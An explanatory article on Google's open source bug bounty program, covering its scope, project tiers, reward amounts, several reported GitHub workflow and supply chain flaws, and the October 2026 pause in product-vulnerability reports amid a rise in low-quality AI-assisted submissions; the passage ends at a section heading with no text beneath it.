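# Google's open source bug bounty and its October 2026 pause

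## How bug bounties work and how Google came to run one for open source

Google's Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program (OSS VRP) is a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who privately report security flaws. It covers the open source software that Google publishes, whose code anyone may read, change and reuse. Google opened the program in August 2022. On October 1, 2026, it temporarily stopped taking reports of flaws in the software itself after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of which it called invalid (Keverenge, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, 2026).

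A company that runs a bug bounty publishes its scope, meaning the products and kinds of flaw it will pay for. Researchers test on their own time, and the company pays only for results. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), an economic analysis of these programs, describes them as winner-take-all because the first person to file a valid report collects the money and anyone who reports the same flaw later normally gets nothing. The researcher keeps the flaw private until the company has fixed it, in exchange for the reward and a promise of legal protection.

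Apart from the rewards, the company's main running cost is triage, which means checking whether a report is real, new and serious, and passing it to whoever can fix it. Bad reports have to be checked too. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* points out that poor or duplicate submissions can push up the cost of triage even while the program finds more real flaws, especially when software helps write the reports. A rejected report earns its sender nothing, but it may have taken very little effort to produce.

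### One report, from discovery to disclosure

A hypothetical library opens picture files, each of which begins with a header giving the picture's size. The library reads the header, sets aside enough memory for that many pixels, and copies the pixels in. If a malformed file's header declares ten pixels but its body holds ten thousand, and the library doesn't compare the two numbers, it writes past the end of that memory and over whatever the program stored there. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. Usually the program just crashes, but an attacker who chooses the extra bytes carefully can sometimes take control of it, and the victim only has to open the picture.

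A researcher who finds this flaw has a file that crashes the library every time. That file, together with any code and instructions another person needs to repeat the crash, is called a proof of concept. Under the open source program's rules as of September 2025, Google asked for a proof of concept that builds against a recent version of the software, steps to reproduce the problem and, where possible, a crash dump, which records the state of the program when it failed. Google also asked for an attack scenario, which explains how somebody could exploit the flaw and to what effect. A crash alone does not show this, because the overflow may endanger nobody if the picture library runs only inside a tool that developers use on their own files.

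The researcher sends all this through a private web form. Google's *Frequently asked questions* page, which covers its bounties in general, describes what happens next. Google takes up to a few days to look at a new report, but looks at urgent ones immediately. A security engineer then tries to reproduce the flaw and assess its impact, which can take a couple of weeks. Engineers grade the quality of the report and the severity and impact of the flaw, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), a study of Google's internal bounty records. If the engineer accepts the report, they file a bug with the team that owns the product and mark the report "Accepted". Otherwise they close it, perhaps because the software is working as intended, the risk is too small to act on, or Google's own staff found the problem first. If another outsider has already reported the flaw, the report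 is labeled "Duplicate".

Google says it receives around 200 reports a week. The page that gives this figure is undated and doesn't break it down by program, so the number is a poor baseline for judging what happened to the open source program in 2026.

An accepted report goes to a panel of senior security staff, which meets weekly and usually decides within two or three weeks. Google's *Our Rewards Philosophy* explains how the panel sets the amount. Members start from the most dangerous attack they can think of, even if the reporter missed it, and rate a flaw lower if exploiting it would require other, undiscovered bugs or very unlikely behavior by the user. If they cannot determine the exact impact, they pay the higher sum. Several reports with the same underlying cause typically earn one reward. An accepted report may still earn nothing, because the panel can decide that it is out of scope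 or a duplicate.

The picture library needs only a short fix that compares the declared size with the real one and refuses any file where they differ. Until that fix is out, the researcher is supposed to stay quiet. In the rules of its main bounty, Google promises to fix bugs "in a sensible timeframe" and asks for reasonable notice before anyone publishes. A researcher who publishes early will usually forfeit the reward. Once an engineer has verified the fix, the researcher can ask Google to post the report on its bug hunting site, after staff remove personal information. The Chrome browser's program instead publishes reports automatically, 14 weeks after the team closes the bug as fixed.

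### Fuzzing and OSS-Fuzz

The researcher might have spotted the missing size check by reading the code, but automated tools often find such bugs first. Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of random or randomly altered inputs until one makes it crash. *Raise or Check?* (2026), a paper on modern fuzzing, recounts how Miller and colleagues tried random strings on 88 programs in the early 1990s and crashed more than 24% of them. Fuzzing suits file parsers because they have to handle whatever bytes arrive. A fuzzer run on the picture library would alter valid pictures a few bytes at a time and eventually change a header so that the size no longer matched.

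Google has offered free fuzzing to open source projects since December 2016 through a service called OSS-Fuzz. A project supplies build instructions and one or more fuzz targets, which are short functions that pass test data to the code. By default, OSS-Fuzz builds each project once a day. A large pool of machines then runs the build on a set of starting inputs and altered versions of them, while checking tools inside the program, called sanitizers, detect misuse of memory as it happens. The service also retests old bugs to check that they are fixed.

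Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016) describes an early case much like the invented one, involving FreeType, a library that draws text on more than a billion devices. A few hours after a change to FreeType's source code, the fuzzer produced an input that made the new code read outside its allotted memory. OSS-Fuzz notified the maintainer, who fixed the bug, and OSS-Fuzz confirmed the fix, all in one day. By May 2025 the service had helped projects find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page, and by that August it covered 1,320 projects.

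Google had been handling machine-found bugs in bulk for years before 2026. When OSS-Fuzz reports a crash, it has just produced that crash itself, and it keeps the input that caused it. A written report from an outsider, however, may describe a crash that never happened, so an engineer has to check it.

### Why open source code needs separate treatment

Google's main bounty covers its web services, including YouTube. Google controls the running copy of each service, so when its engineers fix a flaw there, every user gets the fix. But anyone, whether a researcher or an attacker, can download open source code, study it line by line and run millions of tests on a private machine without Google noticing.

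Other people also build products on Google's open source code. When Google fixes its copy of a library, the users of those products are protected only after each maker adopts the new version, and many are slow to do so. In *Open Source Continues to Fuel Digital Transformation* (2021), Sonatype, which sells tools for managing third-party code, expected developers to download more than 2.2 trillion open source packages that year from the four largest collections. It also found at least one known vulnerability in 29% of the released versions of popular projects.

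In 2013, Google considered a bug bounty for widely used open source projects that other people maintained, but decided against it. Michal Zalewski of its security team explained that bounties attract "a significant volume of spurious traffic", enough to overwhelm a small group of volunteers, as Dark Reading reported in *Google Offers New Bounty Program For Securing Open-Source Software* (2013). He added that fixing a problem often takes more effort than finding it. Google instead created the Patch Rewards Program, which at first paid $500 to $3,133.70 for security improvements to the code. Google paid contributors only after the project's own maintainers accepted their improvements.

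The program Google started nine years later avoids much of this difficulty by concentrating on code that Google publishes. Google's engineers triage the reports, which spares volunteers the work but does not reduce the spurious reports Zalewski had predicted.

### The launch in August 2022

Google had been running bug bounties for years by then, and its first was for open source code. In January 2010 it began paying for flaws in Chromium, the open source project behind the Chrome browser. The base reward was $500, with $1,337 for especially severe or clever finds. Chromium Blog's *Encouraging More Chromium Security Research* (2010) credits Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, with the idea. That November, Google added a bounty for its web services. By the summer of 2022, the company's programs had paid more than $38 million for over 13,000 submissions.

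When Google (2022) announced the OSS VRP on August 30, it cited the growth of attacks on the software supply chain, which is the source code, build systems and package repositories through which software reaches its users. It named two incidents. In the first, in early 2021, attackers altered a script distributed by Codecov, a company whose tool measures how thoroughly tests cover a program. The altered script sent them passwords and keys from customers' build systems. The second was Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j that became public in December 2021. It let attackers run their own code on a server by getting the server to log a specially written line of text. A US Homeland Security official said the flaw might take a "decade or longer" to clear up, according to The Record's *Google announces open source vulnerability reward program after Log4j, Codecov issues*.

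The program has a separate category for each of these failures. The Codecov attack was a supply chain compromise, in which attackers tampered with what the company delivered. Log4Shell was a product vulnerability, a mistake in the software itself, and Google paused this category in 2026. The program also covered "other security issues", such as leaked credentials and weak passwords.

Google's announcement also cited a 650% rise in one year in attacks on the open source supply chain. It gave no source, but the number matches one that Sonatype published in September 2021, three months before Log4Shell became public. Sonatype's count was narrower than Google's wording suggests. The most common attack in its data was dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a package under the same name as a company's internal one, with a higher version number, so that the company's systems fetch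 the wrong package. Typosquatting, which relies on names that resemble those of popular packages, came second, followed by the planting of malicious code, according to SC Media's *Advanced software supply chain attacks spike*. The list does not include accidental flaws like the one in Log4j. By September 2025, the program's rules also generally ruled out rewards for dependency confusion and typosquatting, unless the researcher could show that they led to a compromise of the packages Google distributes. The 650% figure is decent evidence that attackers had turned their attention to open source, but it is little help in estimating how many flaws eligible for a reward existed in Google's code.

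A Google spokesperson also told The Record that more researchers had taken an interest in open source after Codecov and Log4Shell, and that Google wanted to encourage them with clear scope and rewards.

The advertised rewards ran from $100 to $31,337, depending on the severity of the flaw and the importance of the project, with the top awards reserved for a short list of sensitive projects. The upper figure is a hacker joke in which digits stand for the letters of "elite". Google offered to double any reward a researcher gave to charity, and promised to move a report to another of its programs if that program would pay more.

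### Google's other reward programs

Google runs separate bounty programs for open source, web services (the main program), Android and Google's devices, Chrome, Google Cloud, and abuse, which means ways of misusing a service. In 2025 Google moved flaws in its AI products from the abuse program to their own program. Each program has its own rules and reward amounts, but all follow the same basic procedure of triage followed by a panel.

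Google's bug bounty programs together paid 747 researchers $17.1 million in 2025, a record, up from $11.8 million in 2024, according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*. That is more than a fifth of the $81.6 million Google had paid since 2010. The number of researchers grew by only 13%, so the average payment per researcher rose by more than a quarter, to about $22,900. Chrome accounted for $3.7 million, Cloud for $3.57 million, and Android and devices for $2.9 million. SecurityWeek also reports over $890,000 for AI flaws and $482,000 for other abuse reports. The open source program accounted for about 2% of the total.

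## Which projects the program covered

The program covers the latest versions of the software in the public repositories of GitHub organizations that Google owns, plus selected repositories on other platforms. A repository is an online folder that holds a project's code and the record of changes to it. On GitHub, a code hosting service, related repositories belong to a shared account called an organization. Google (2022) gave Google, GoogleAPIs and GoogleCloudPlatform as examples of the organizations covered. Poireault (2026) described the same scope four years later in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*.

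The program covers only the latest versions, so a researcher who finds a flaw in an old release has to check that it is still in the current one. Personal projects are generally out of scope, but Google wants reports of any that expose a password or key that can be used to change Google's code.

The program also covers each repository's settings. These include the rules for who may change the code, the configuration of GitHub apps (add-on programs with their own permissions), and GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. A project using Actions stores a file called a workflow, which lists commands for GitHub to run on its own machines whenever a chosen event occurs, such as an outsider proposing a change. Some workflows only test the code, while others publish releases and need a password or a temporary access key, called a token, to do so.

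A guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, explains why these files matter. It lists running untrusted code in a "privileged" workflow, such as one that can write to a repository, among the most common forms of attack (OpenSSF, 2024). An outsider who does this may be able to change the software that Google publishes without finding a mistake in the software itself.

### Project tiers

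Google ranks the repositories by how sensitive and critical they are, and the rank affects the reward. At launch the top tier, called flagship, held five projects, which Help Net Security's *Google invites bug hunters to scrutinize its open source projects* (2022) briefly described:

- Bazel, a tool that automates building and testing software
- Angular, a framework for web applications
- Go, a programming language
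- Protocol Buffers, a format for structured data
- Fuchsia, an operating system

Google said in 2022 that it planned to add more flagship projects, and its rules still promised this in September 2025.

A repository belongs to the standard tier unless it meets the criteria for another tier. As of September 2025, Google described typical standard and low-priority projects as follows.

| | Standard | Low-priority |
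|---|---|---|
| Development | Active and open to new changes | None |
| Contents | A library, a framework or a product for end users | No executable code, or code that accompanies research by Google staff |
| Distribution | Packages in a popular registry, such as npm or PyPI | Little or no community impact; no automated build and test system |
| Maturity | Stable, release candidate or late beta | Marked "experimental", "sample" or "not an official Google product" |
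| GitHub organization | Any not listed for another tier | "google-research", "googleinterns", "googlearchived" and similar |

Standard projects typically meet all the conditions in their column, while low-priority projects have "some combination" of theirs. A popular, stable library with no automated build system has one low-priority feature, so a researcher could not tell from the criteria alone which tier it belonged to. The tier mattered because Google paid nothing for flaws in low-priority projects.

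By 2026 Google had four tiers, from OT0 (flagship) to OT3 (low priority), according to Markovic (2026) in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Rudra (2026), in *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program*, identifies OT2 as standard, so OT1 must fall between flagship and standard. Google was using the new labels by January 2026, when it sent a researcher a decision that described Angular as a flagship project and marked it OT0. The line between OT1 and OT2 became important that April, when Google stopped rewarding product vulnerabilities in OT2 and OT3.

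Google keeps its tier list in a public GitHub folder named "oss-repository-tier", inside a repository of its resources for bug hunters, so researchers do not have to work out a project's tier from the criteria.

In 2024 Google treated Flank, a tool that runs many tests of a phone app at the same time, as a standard project, according to adnanthekhan (2024) in *An Obscure Actions Workflow Vulnerability in Google's Flank*. Google put Accompanist, a set of add-on libraries for building Android apps, in the same tier that year. Both decisions date from the three-tier system, so they do not show whether either project later moved to OT1.

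### Other people's libraries and services

Most software includes dependencies, which are libraries that somebody else wrote. A flaw in a dependency can make Google's own package unsafe, so the program covers dependencies too, on three conditions. The researcher must first report the flaw to the library's owner and make sure the owner fixes it. They must then wait at least 30 days after the fix comes out before telling Google. Finally, they must show that an attacker could trigger or exploit the flaw in Google's code, not just that a Google project includes the library.

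Google says it chose this order because it likes to learn about flaws in its own code first and believes outside authors should have the same advantage. The rules do not cover cases where the owner never fixes the flaw, so on a literal reading the 30 days would never begin in those cases.

Google doesn't pay for flaws in the outside services it uses to store, build and distribute its code, such as GitHub and package registries. Its reason is that it cannot authorize anyone to test other companies' systems. It does accept reports about how it has configured those services or connected them to its projects.

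The terms of GitHub's own bounty help show where its responsibility ends and Google's begins. GitHub deliberately gives users full control of the temporary machine that runs their workflow, so taking control of that machine is not a flaw. GitHub would pay for a flaw that exposed information on another user's machine. But if Google writes a workflow that lets a stranger's code read a powerful token, the mistake is Google's, even though the workflow runs on GitHub's machines. Google's program page, *OSS VRP*, lists this kind of leak as its first example of a valid issue.

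### Flaws in Cloud and AI products

If a flaw in Google's open source code is closely linked to a Google Cloud or AI product, Google directs the report to the bounty program for that product, so that it reaches the team best placed to deal with it, as Poireault explains. A flaw in a GoogleCloudPlatform repository may therefore belong to the Cloud program, even though GoogleCloudPlatform was one of the organizations Google named when it opened the open source program.

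"Closely linked" is a loose test, but the AI program's scope makes it somewhat clearer. According to SecurityWeek, that program covers attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information without the user's approval, or extract a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. Suppose Google published an open source tool that connects an AI assistant to a user's files. A flaw that let an attacker extract those files through the assistant would fit the AI program. If an attacker could replace the published tool with a doctored copy, that would be a supply chain compromise, which fits the open source program better.

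The open source program covered the Flank report even though Flank works with Firebase Test Lab, Google's online service for testing apps. The flaw let anyone with a GitHub account steal credentials for a Google service account, which is an account that software uses instead of a person. adnanthekhan reports that Google rewarded the finding as a supply chain compromise of a standard open source project.

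Researchers who cannot tell which program to use can send the report to Google's main bounty, which Google recommends in case of doubt.

### Four borderline cases

An archived repository is one that people can still read and copy but nobody can change. If it was public and belonged to a Google organization, it fell within the program's general scope. But a lack of active development was a feature of low-priority projects, and standard projects were not normally archived. A researcher could report a flaw in an archived repository but should not have expected money for it.

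Google's researchers often publish code alongside a paper. The criteria place such code in the low-priority tier because of its purpose and, if it is in "google-research", also because of its location. Research code is harder to classify when it has grown into a stable, actively maintained package with many users but is still in "google-research". It could meet every typical condition for a standard project. But Google reserves the standard tier for repositories that the criteria for other tiers do not explicitly mention, so read literally, the criteria would keep the package in the low-priority tier, and bug reports about it would earn nothing. Google could still make an exception in its tier list.

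Go is a flagship project, but that does not bring every program written in Go into scope. Suppose volunteers maintain a library that Go code imports to unpack zip files, and the library doesn't check the file names inside them. A malicious zip file could then use a name that points outside the intended folder and overwrite a file elsewhere on the computer. Google lists this flaw, called path traversal, among its examples of product vulnerabilities.

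If a volunteer-run Go library for unpacking zip files has a flaw, Google's bounty can cover it only if a Google project imports the library. The researcher reports the flaw to the volunteers first. If they release a fix on March 1, the researcher can go to Google on March 31 with a zip file that makes Google's program overwrite a file it shouldn't. If Google's program only lists the names in a zip file and never unpacks it, the attack fails and the researcher can't claim a bounty.

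The wait creates another problem because the program covers only the latest version of Google's software. If Google's engineers adopt the fixed library during March, the latest version no longer has the flaw by the time the researcher is allowed to report it. If the two rules are applied strictly, a researcher earns a reward only when Google has been slow to update. The rules are a reasonable way to catch missed updates, but they give researchers little incentive to look for new flaws in other people's libraries.

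The result would be different if the faulty code were in Go's standard library, the collection of packages that comes with the language. That is Google's code, so the researcher would report to Google directly, with no waiting period. Google would still generally not pay if the actual mistake were in an outside program, such as one that passed unchecked file names to a function documented as requiring checked ones.

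**A misconfigured GitHub workflow** is the clearest of the four, because Google expressly includes workflow settings. It can still be hard to say whose flaw it is, as an incident involving Accompanist shows. One of Accompanist's workflows used Release Drafter, an outside add-on that drafts release notes. The workflow requested the add-on by a version tag, "v5", which the add-on's owners can move to different code. It is safer to use the long identifier of one exact version, which nobody can redirect.

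Release Drafter itself had a flaw that let anyone with a GitHub account obtain a token that could move its tags. An attacker could have pointed the "v5" tag at malicious code. The next change to Accompanist's main branch would then have run that code with permission to rewrite Accompanist. Because Google doesn't own Release Drafter, the researcher could not attack it and carried out the whole attack on private copies of the two repositories (adnanthekhan, 2024, *Release-Drafter To google/accompanist Compromise*).

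Google accepted the report and paid. Release Drafter's maintainers released a fix on November 1, 2024, and on November 11 the researcher published an account that mentions the reward. Under the September 2025 rule for dependencies, the researcher would have had to wait until December. Google seems instead to have treated the problem as a flaw in its own configuration, since it had chosen a movable tag and given the workflow more power than was wise.

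In a later case, Google based the tier on the project that the attack could reach, even though the flaw was in a side repository. In December 2025 the same researcher found a faulty workflow in angular/dev-infra, which holds tools for the Angular team. The workflow could not change any code and held no passwords, but the researcher used it to steal the access token of an Angular bot account, and then described in writing how an attacker could get from there to Angular's main code. According to adnanthekhan's *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular*, Google classed the report as a supply chain compromise of a flagship project.

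The accounts of the Flank, Accompanist and Angular decisions all come from one successful researcher, adnanthekhan, so they are better evidence of what Google would accept than of what it rejected. In the Angular case, the researcher believed Google would have paid nothing for a report that showed only the first step, running a harmless command in the side repository.

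## Which findings Google paid for, and how much

Google paid $31,337 for the Angular report, the highest reward the program advertised. Under the September 2025 rules, a mistake in Angular's own code would typically have earned $7,500 at most. Google sorts findings into supply chain compromises, product vulnerabilities and other security issues, and pays far more for supply chain compromises than for anything else. Since October 1, 2026, Google has not accepted reports of product vulnerabilities but still accepts supply chain reports, as Rudra notes.

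### Supply chain compromises

A supply chain compromise lets an attacker change the source code, finished builds or packages that Google distributes, even if the code Google's developers wrote has no mistakes. Google's examples include the ability to put code on a repository's main branch, faulty settings in the systems that build and release software, leaked passwords for publishing packages, and stolen signing keys, which let an attacker pass off a package as Google's.

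A GitHub token typically leaks through a workflow like this:

1. A stranger copies the project, changes the copy and asks the owners to merge the change. Anyone with a GitHub account can make such a request, called a pull request.
2. A workflow starts automatically in order to test the change. Some trigger events give the workflow the project's own privileges, including a token that can write to the repository.
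3. The workflow fetches the stranger's version of the code and runs its tests. The stranger may have altered those tests, so the workflow is now carrying out the stranger's commands.
4. The commands send the token to the stranger, who can use it while it remains valid.

The consequences depend on the project's settings. According to OpenSSF, an attacker inside a workflow may be able to steal other secrets, fake the results of the checks on a malicious contribution, or tamper with release files. The attacker may also be able to write to the main branch, unless the owners have protected it.

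Flank leaked its token in this way when somebody commented on a pull request, which triggered its workflow. adnanthekhan used an altered build file to obtain a token with write access. The flaw had been in the repository for more than three years, since December 2020. Google accepted the report within a day. A week after receiving it, Google paid $7,500, and it fixed the workflow six days after that.

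### Product vulnerabilities

Google defines a product vulnerability as a mistake in design or code that substantially affects the confidentiality or integrity of user data in software built with its open source code. In other words, an attacker can read data that should be private or change data that should be safe. The definition leaves out availability, so a bug that only lets an attacker crash a program does not meet it. The picture library's missing size check would probably qualify if Google published the library, because Google lists memory corruption in file parsers as an example. It also lists failures in sanitizer functions, which are supposed to strip dangerous code out of text before a program displays it. (These have nothing to do with the sanitizers that OSS-Fuzz uses to detect memory errors.)

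Google's example on the *OSS VRP* page is a flaw in how Angular handled frames. A web page can display other content inside a frame, and its author can add a "sandbox" setting that limits what the content may do, for instance by forbidding scripts. Angular's *Unsafe bindings on an iframe element* explains that a page should apply this setting before telling the frame what to load. Otherwise the content can load without the restrictions.

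Angular builds pages from templates, which can include bindings that fill in settings with values the program supplies while it runs. Suppose a webmail site shows each message in a frame and uses a binding to forbid scripts there. If an attacker sends a message containing a script, and Angular loads the message before applying the restriction, the script runs. If the site has also passed the message to the frame as part of its own page, the browser gives the script the same access as the site's own code, so the script can read the victim's other mail. This kind of attack is called cross-site scripting.

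Angular now raises an error if a developer tries to bind the sandbox setting. The developer must instead write a fixed value into the template, so the frame is restricted from the moment Angular creates it.

Angular's developers published the mistake in this example themselves, and any site that used the feature in the same way inherited it. The attacker never accesses Google's repositories or build systems.

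### Other security issues

The third category covers problems that affect a project's security but that Google does not regard as technical vulnerabilities. The first example is a credential with write access stored in a personal project, such as a collection of dotfiles, which hold a developer's tool preferences. Many developers publish their dotfiles so that they can copy them to a new computer. If a Google developer leaves an access token in one of these files, anyone who reads it can use the token to change Google's code, even though every program involved has worked as designed.

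The program also covers credentials exposed in publicly stored backups, weak passwords on outside build services whose password policy Google doesn't control, and installation instructions that put a project's developers at risk.

The line between supply chain compromises and other security issues is unclear. A token in a dotfile can give an attacker the same access as a token leaked by a workflow, and the ability to change a main branch is Google's first example of a supply chain compromise. For a flagship project in 2025, the typical reward was $1,000 for other security issues and at least $3,133.70 for supply chain compromises. Google published no rule for choosing between the two categories, so the panel had to decide.

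### Findings that could fit two categories

**Insecure sample code** is on Google's list of product vulnerabilities, even though documentation isn't part of the running program. Developers copy examples, so if a guide shows them how to display a visitor's comment without first removing any scripts, they may build the flaw into their own sites and expose their users to attack.

If an installation guide tells contributors to download a file over an unprotected connection and run it, an attacker could replace the file and take over their computers. Google would put this flaw in a different category, "other security issues", because it endangers the people working on the product. If the guide correctly warns developers to clean up visitors' comments but a developer ignores the warning, Google generally pays nothing, because the mistake is in the developer's code.

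The reward can also depend on where the sample appears. Some projects keep their documentation in a separate repository with no executable code, which is a feature of the low-priority tier. A researcher might therefore earn up to $7,500 for an insecure example in a flagship project's main repository and nothing for the same text on a separate documentation site.

**A flaw in a build tool** is harder to classify. Developers use Bazel to build other software, but Google's supply chain category concerns the software that Google distributes. Suppose a bug in Bazel let a malicious library overwrite a safe one while a bank was building its app. The bank's supply chain would be compromised, but Google could reasonably class the bug as a product vulnerability, since the mistake is in Bazel's code and the harm falls on a Bazel user. A researcher who showed that an attacker could use the same bug to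 tamper with Google's own packages would have a good argument for the supply chain category. That is a realistic possibility, because Google and Angular both use Bazel, according to the security company Cycode.

Cycode itself found a flaw in 2023 that was easier to place, since it lay in the workflows that Bazel's developers used to manage the project, not in Bazel's build code. Anyone can open an issue on GitHub, a public note about a bug or a request. One of Bazel's workflows copied the text of certain issues into a script without ensuring that the computer would treat it as plain text. An attacker could hide a command in an issue and wait for a maintainer to assign the issue to a planned release, which started the workflow. The command would then have run with permission to change Bazel's code. Cycode tested the attack on a replica of the repository and reported it on November 1. Google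 limited the workflow's permissions a week later, merged a fix for the script on December 5 and paid $13,337 on December 12.

A single flaw in Gerrit, Google's tool for reviewing code changes before a project accepts them, could have both kinds of effect. *GerriScary* (2025), by the security company Tenable, describes a vulnerability that let people submit code without authorization to at least 18 Google projects, including Bazel and the programming language Dart. That matches Google's first example of a supply chain compromise. Tenable warned that other organizations using Gerrit might also be at risk. For them, the flaw was in a product that Google had supplied.

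In cases like these, the category depends partly on what the researcher proves. The bot token that adnanthekhan stole could not write to Angular's branches, so the report's case for the supply chain category depended on the written account of the remaining steps. Since the pause began, researchers who can show only that a build tool has a bug cannot report it to the open source program.

### The 2025 reward table

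These were the typical rewards in September 2025, before Google cut rewards for the lower tiers in April 2026.

| Category | Flagship projects | Standard projects | Low-priority projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | $3,133.70 to $31,337 | $1,337 to $13,337 | Nothing |
| Product vulnerability | $500 to $7,500 | $101 to $3,133.70 | Nothing |
| Other security issue | $1,000 | $500 | Nothing |

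In both paid tiers, the top reward for a supply chain compromise was a little over four times the top reward for a product vulnerability. The type of finding could affect the reward more than the project it was found in. The smallest typical reward for a supply chain compromise in a flagship project was the same as the largest for a product vulnerability in a standard project.

Google said at the launch that it wanted researchers to focus on findings with the greatest impact on the supply chain, and the table fits that aim. The difference also makes sense given the risks. Someone who can tamper with a package chooses what the malicious code does and can reach everyone who installs that version, while someone exploiting a product vulnerability can do only what the flaw allows, and only in programs that use the faulty feature.

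Because Google paid fixed sums for other security issues, some of them earned more than a minor product vulnerability. Such a vulnerability in a flagship project could earn $500, while Google typically paid $1,000 for a password left in a public backup.

### How the panel chose the amount

The panel could pay more than the table listed for unusually clever or severe findings, and sometimes added around $1,000 for one it particularly liked. Rewards in the standard tier also varied with the project's importance, because the tier included many very different projects.

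The usual limit of one reward per underlying cause matters most for bugs found with automated tools. A fuzzer might produce 200 malformed image files that all crash a library because of one missing size check. A researcher who submitted all 200 would normally earn one reward, because one fix would stop every crash. The panel could also decide that a single report described several separate bugs.

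If the researcher had given the $7,500 for Flank to an established charity, Google could have doubled it to $15,000. If nobody claimed a reward within 12 months, Google gave it to a charity it chose. It did not pay people on sanctions lists, anyone in Russia, or employees of Google or its partner companies who develop the software involved. Google reserved the right to cancel the program at any time.

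The awards researchers have made public give some idea of how the panel used its discretion. Google paid $7,500 each for the findings in Flank and Accompanist, close to the middle of the range for a supply chain compromise in a standard project. It paid $13,337 for the one in Bazel, the top of that range, although Bazel had been a flagship project since the launch and flagship awards could go much higher. The award may have been lower because the attack needed a maintainer's unwitting help, but Cycode did not report how Google set the amount.

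The Angular attack needed such help too, and Google paid the maximum. The researcher broke the attack into ten steps and carried out only the first three, because testing the rest would have meant making dangerous changes to Angular itself. Several of the remaining steps depended on Angular's staff approving and merging a routine update, as they normally would. The panel described Angular as "highly critical" and evidently found the written argument convincing. These awards suggest that the panel judged how likely an attack was to succeed and did not require a full demonstration.

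Automated tools helped find at least three of these four flaws. The scanner that found the Flank flaw could check 20,000 to 30,000 repositories in a few hours on a laptop. It flagged roughly 2,000 of them for review, and adnanthekhan estimated that 70% of its alerts were false alarms, most of which a knowledgeable person could dismiss at a glance. The researcher tested the Flank flaw and sent Google a working attack. Reporting every alert unchecked would have left repository owners with about 1,400 worthless reports.

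### Results by year

In its review of 2022, Google (2023) reported that more than 100 researchers had taken part in the open source program since August and had earned over $110,000 in total. Google's *Vulnerability Reward Program* (2024), the review of 2023, put payments across all the company's bounties at $10 million but gave no separate figure for open source. Google (2025) also gave no open source figure in its review of 2024.

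In 2025, the open source program received 192 reports and rewarded 62 of them, paying just under $330,000, according to heise online's news report *Google*. Payments in the program's first six months were equivalent to about $220,000 a year, so annual payments had grown by roughly half by 2025.

The open source program was still small. Its 192 reports averaged fewer than four a week, and its rewards were about 2% of Google's total. Google paid $1.6 million for 130 reports at a single invitation-only event for its Cloud products in June 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. That is nearly five times what the open source program paid all year.

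heise online described open source as lagging significantly behind the other programs, which is true of its size. It is less true of the money Google spent per report. The Cloud program handled 1,774 reports in 2025 and paid about $2,000 for each one, counting those that earned nothing. The open source program paid about $1,700.

Google rewarded 32% of the open source reports. The share of valid reports was probably higher, since a real flaw could go unpaid if it was in a low-priority project or another researcher had reported it first. The 32% figure may also be slightly off because Google received some reports in one year and rewarded them in the next. For example, it received the Angular report in December 2025 but did not award the $31,337 until late January 2026.

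The published totals do not separate rewards by category, but the mean reward, about $5,300, allows some inference about what Google paid for. Google's usual maximum for a product vulnerability in a standard project was $3,133.70, so those awards alone could not have produced that mean. Product vulnerabilities in flagship projects could have done so only if they were unusually serious. If all 62 awards had been for flagship product vulnerabilities at $4,000, the middle of their range, Google would have paid $248,000, about $80,000 less than it did.

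Supply chain awards explain the total more easily. If they averaged $7,500, which is what Google paid for Flank and Accompanist, and the other awards averaged $1,500, then about 39 of the 62 awards were for supply chain compromises. But nine awards at the $31,337 maximum and 53 averaging about $850 would give about the same total. The number of supply chain awards is therefore very uncertain, though they account for more than 85% of the money in both calculations.

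On those assumptions, Google paid only about $35,000 to $45,000 in rewards in 2025 for product vulnerabilities and other security issues combined. At that rate, closing the program to product vulnerabilities would save little reward money, and much more of the saving would have to come from engineers spending less time checking reports.

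## What made a report valid, and how the rules tightened in March and April 2026

About 90% of the reports submitted through Google's form are invalid because they have "little or no practical significance to product security", according to *Bug Hunter University*, Google's collection of guides for researchers. The figure is undated and isn't specific to open source. The wording shows that Google judges reports by their practical significance as well as their accuracy, so a report can describe the code correctly and still be invalid.

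News coverage of the program in 2026 tended to treat several separate questions as one: whether the person who submitted a report used AI, whether the report is true, whether the flaw matters to security, and whether Google pays for it. Markovic, for example, wrote of "invalid, AI-generated submissions" under a headline about "AI slop".

### AI use, accuracy, impact and reward

Arntz (2026), in *Google pauses open source bug bounty program after rise in AI submissions*, points out that AI-assisted reports can be valid and that poor reports don't always come from AI. Chromium's *Shepherding AI Reports*, the Chrome security team's guide for triage staff, says that AI-generated reports are "often nonsense" but that using AI does not automatically make a report invalid.

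The quality of AI-assisted reports also changes as the models improve. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the file transfer tool curl, saw more of them over the past year, CyberScoop reports. But the number of low-quality ones had fallen significantly since March 2026, which he credited to better models. Curl had also ended its bounty early in the year, which may have discouraged people who only wanted the money.

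Factually wrong reports long predate AI chatbots. Google's *Verify the output of the tools* describes a scanner that flagged a flaw in a YouTube script written in the programming language PHP. YouTube doesn't use PHP, and the script did not exist. The reporter had written a long explanation of the danger without visiting the page. The supposed flaw was an SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in ordinary input. Google received more than 80 reports of SQL injection in 2014, and none of them earned a reward or credit.

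Other reports are accurate but describe something Google doesn't consider a security problem. In September 2025 a researcher tested Longfellow-ZK, a Google library for proving facts about a person's identity without revealing the underlying document. If a program passed too large a number to one of the library's functions, the library shut down the whole program. The researcher sent Google a working demonstration, and Google closed the report the next day as "not severe enough for us to track it as a security bug", according to oblivionsage's *Finding a DoS in Google's Longfellow-ZK (And Getting Rejected)*.

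The researcher objected that malformed data could bring down an identity service that used the library. That is a fair concern, but the open source program's definition of a product vulnerability doesn't cover availability. The demonstration also called the function directly, so it didn't show that untrusted data could reach the function.

Even a valid report can go unpaid, for instance because the flaw is in a low-priority project or somebody else reported it first.

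### Two bad reports about the same code

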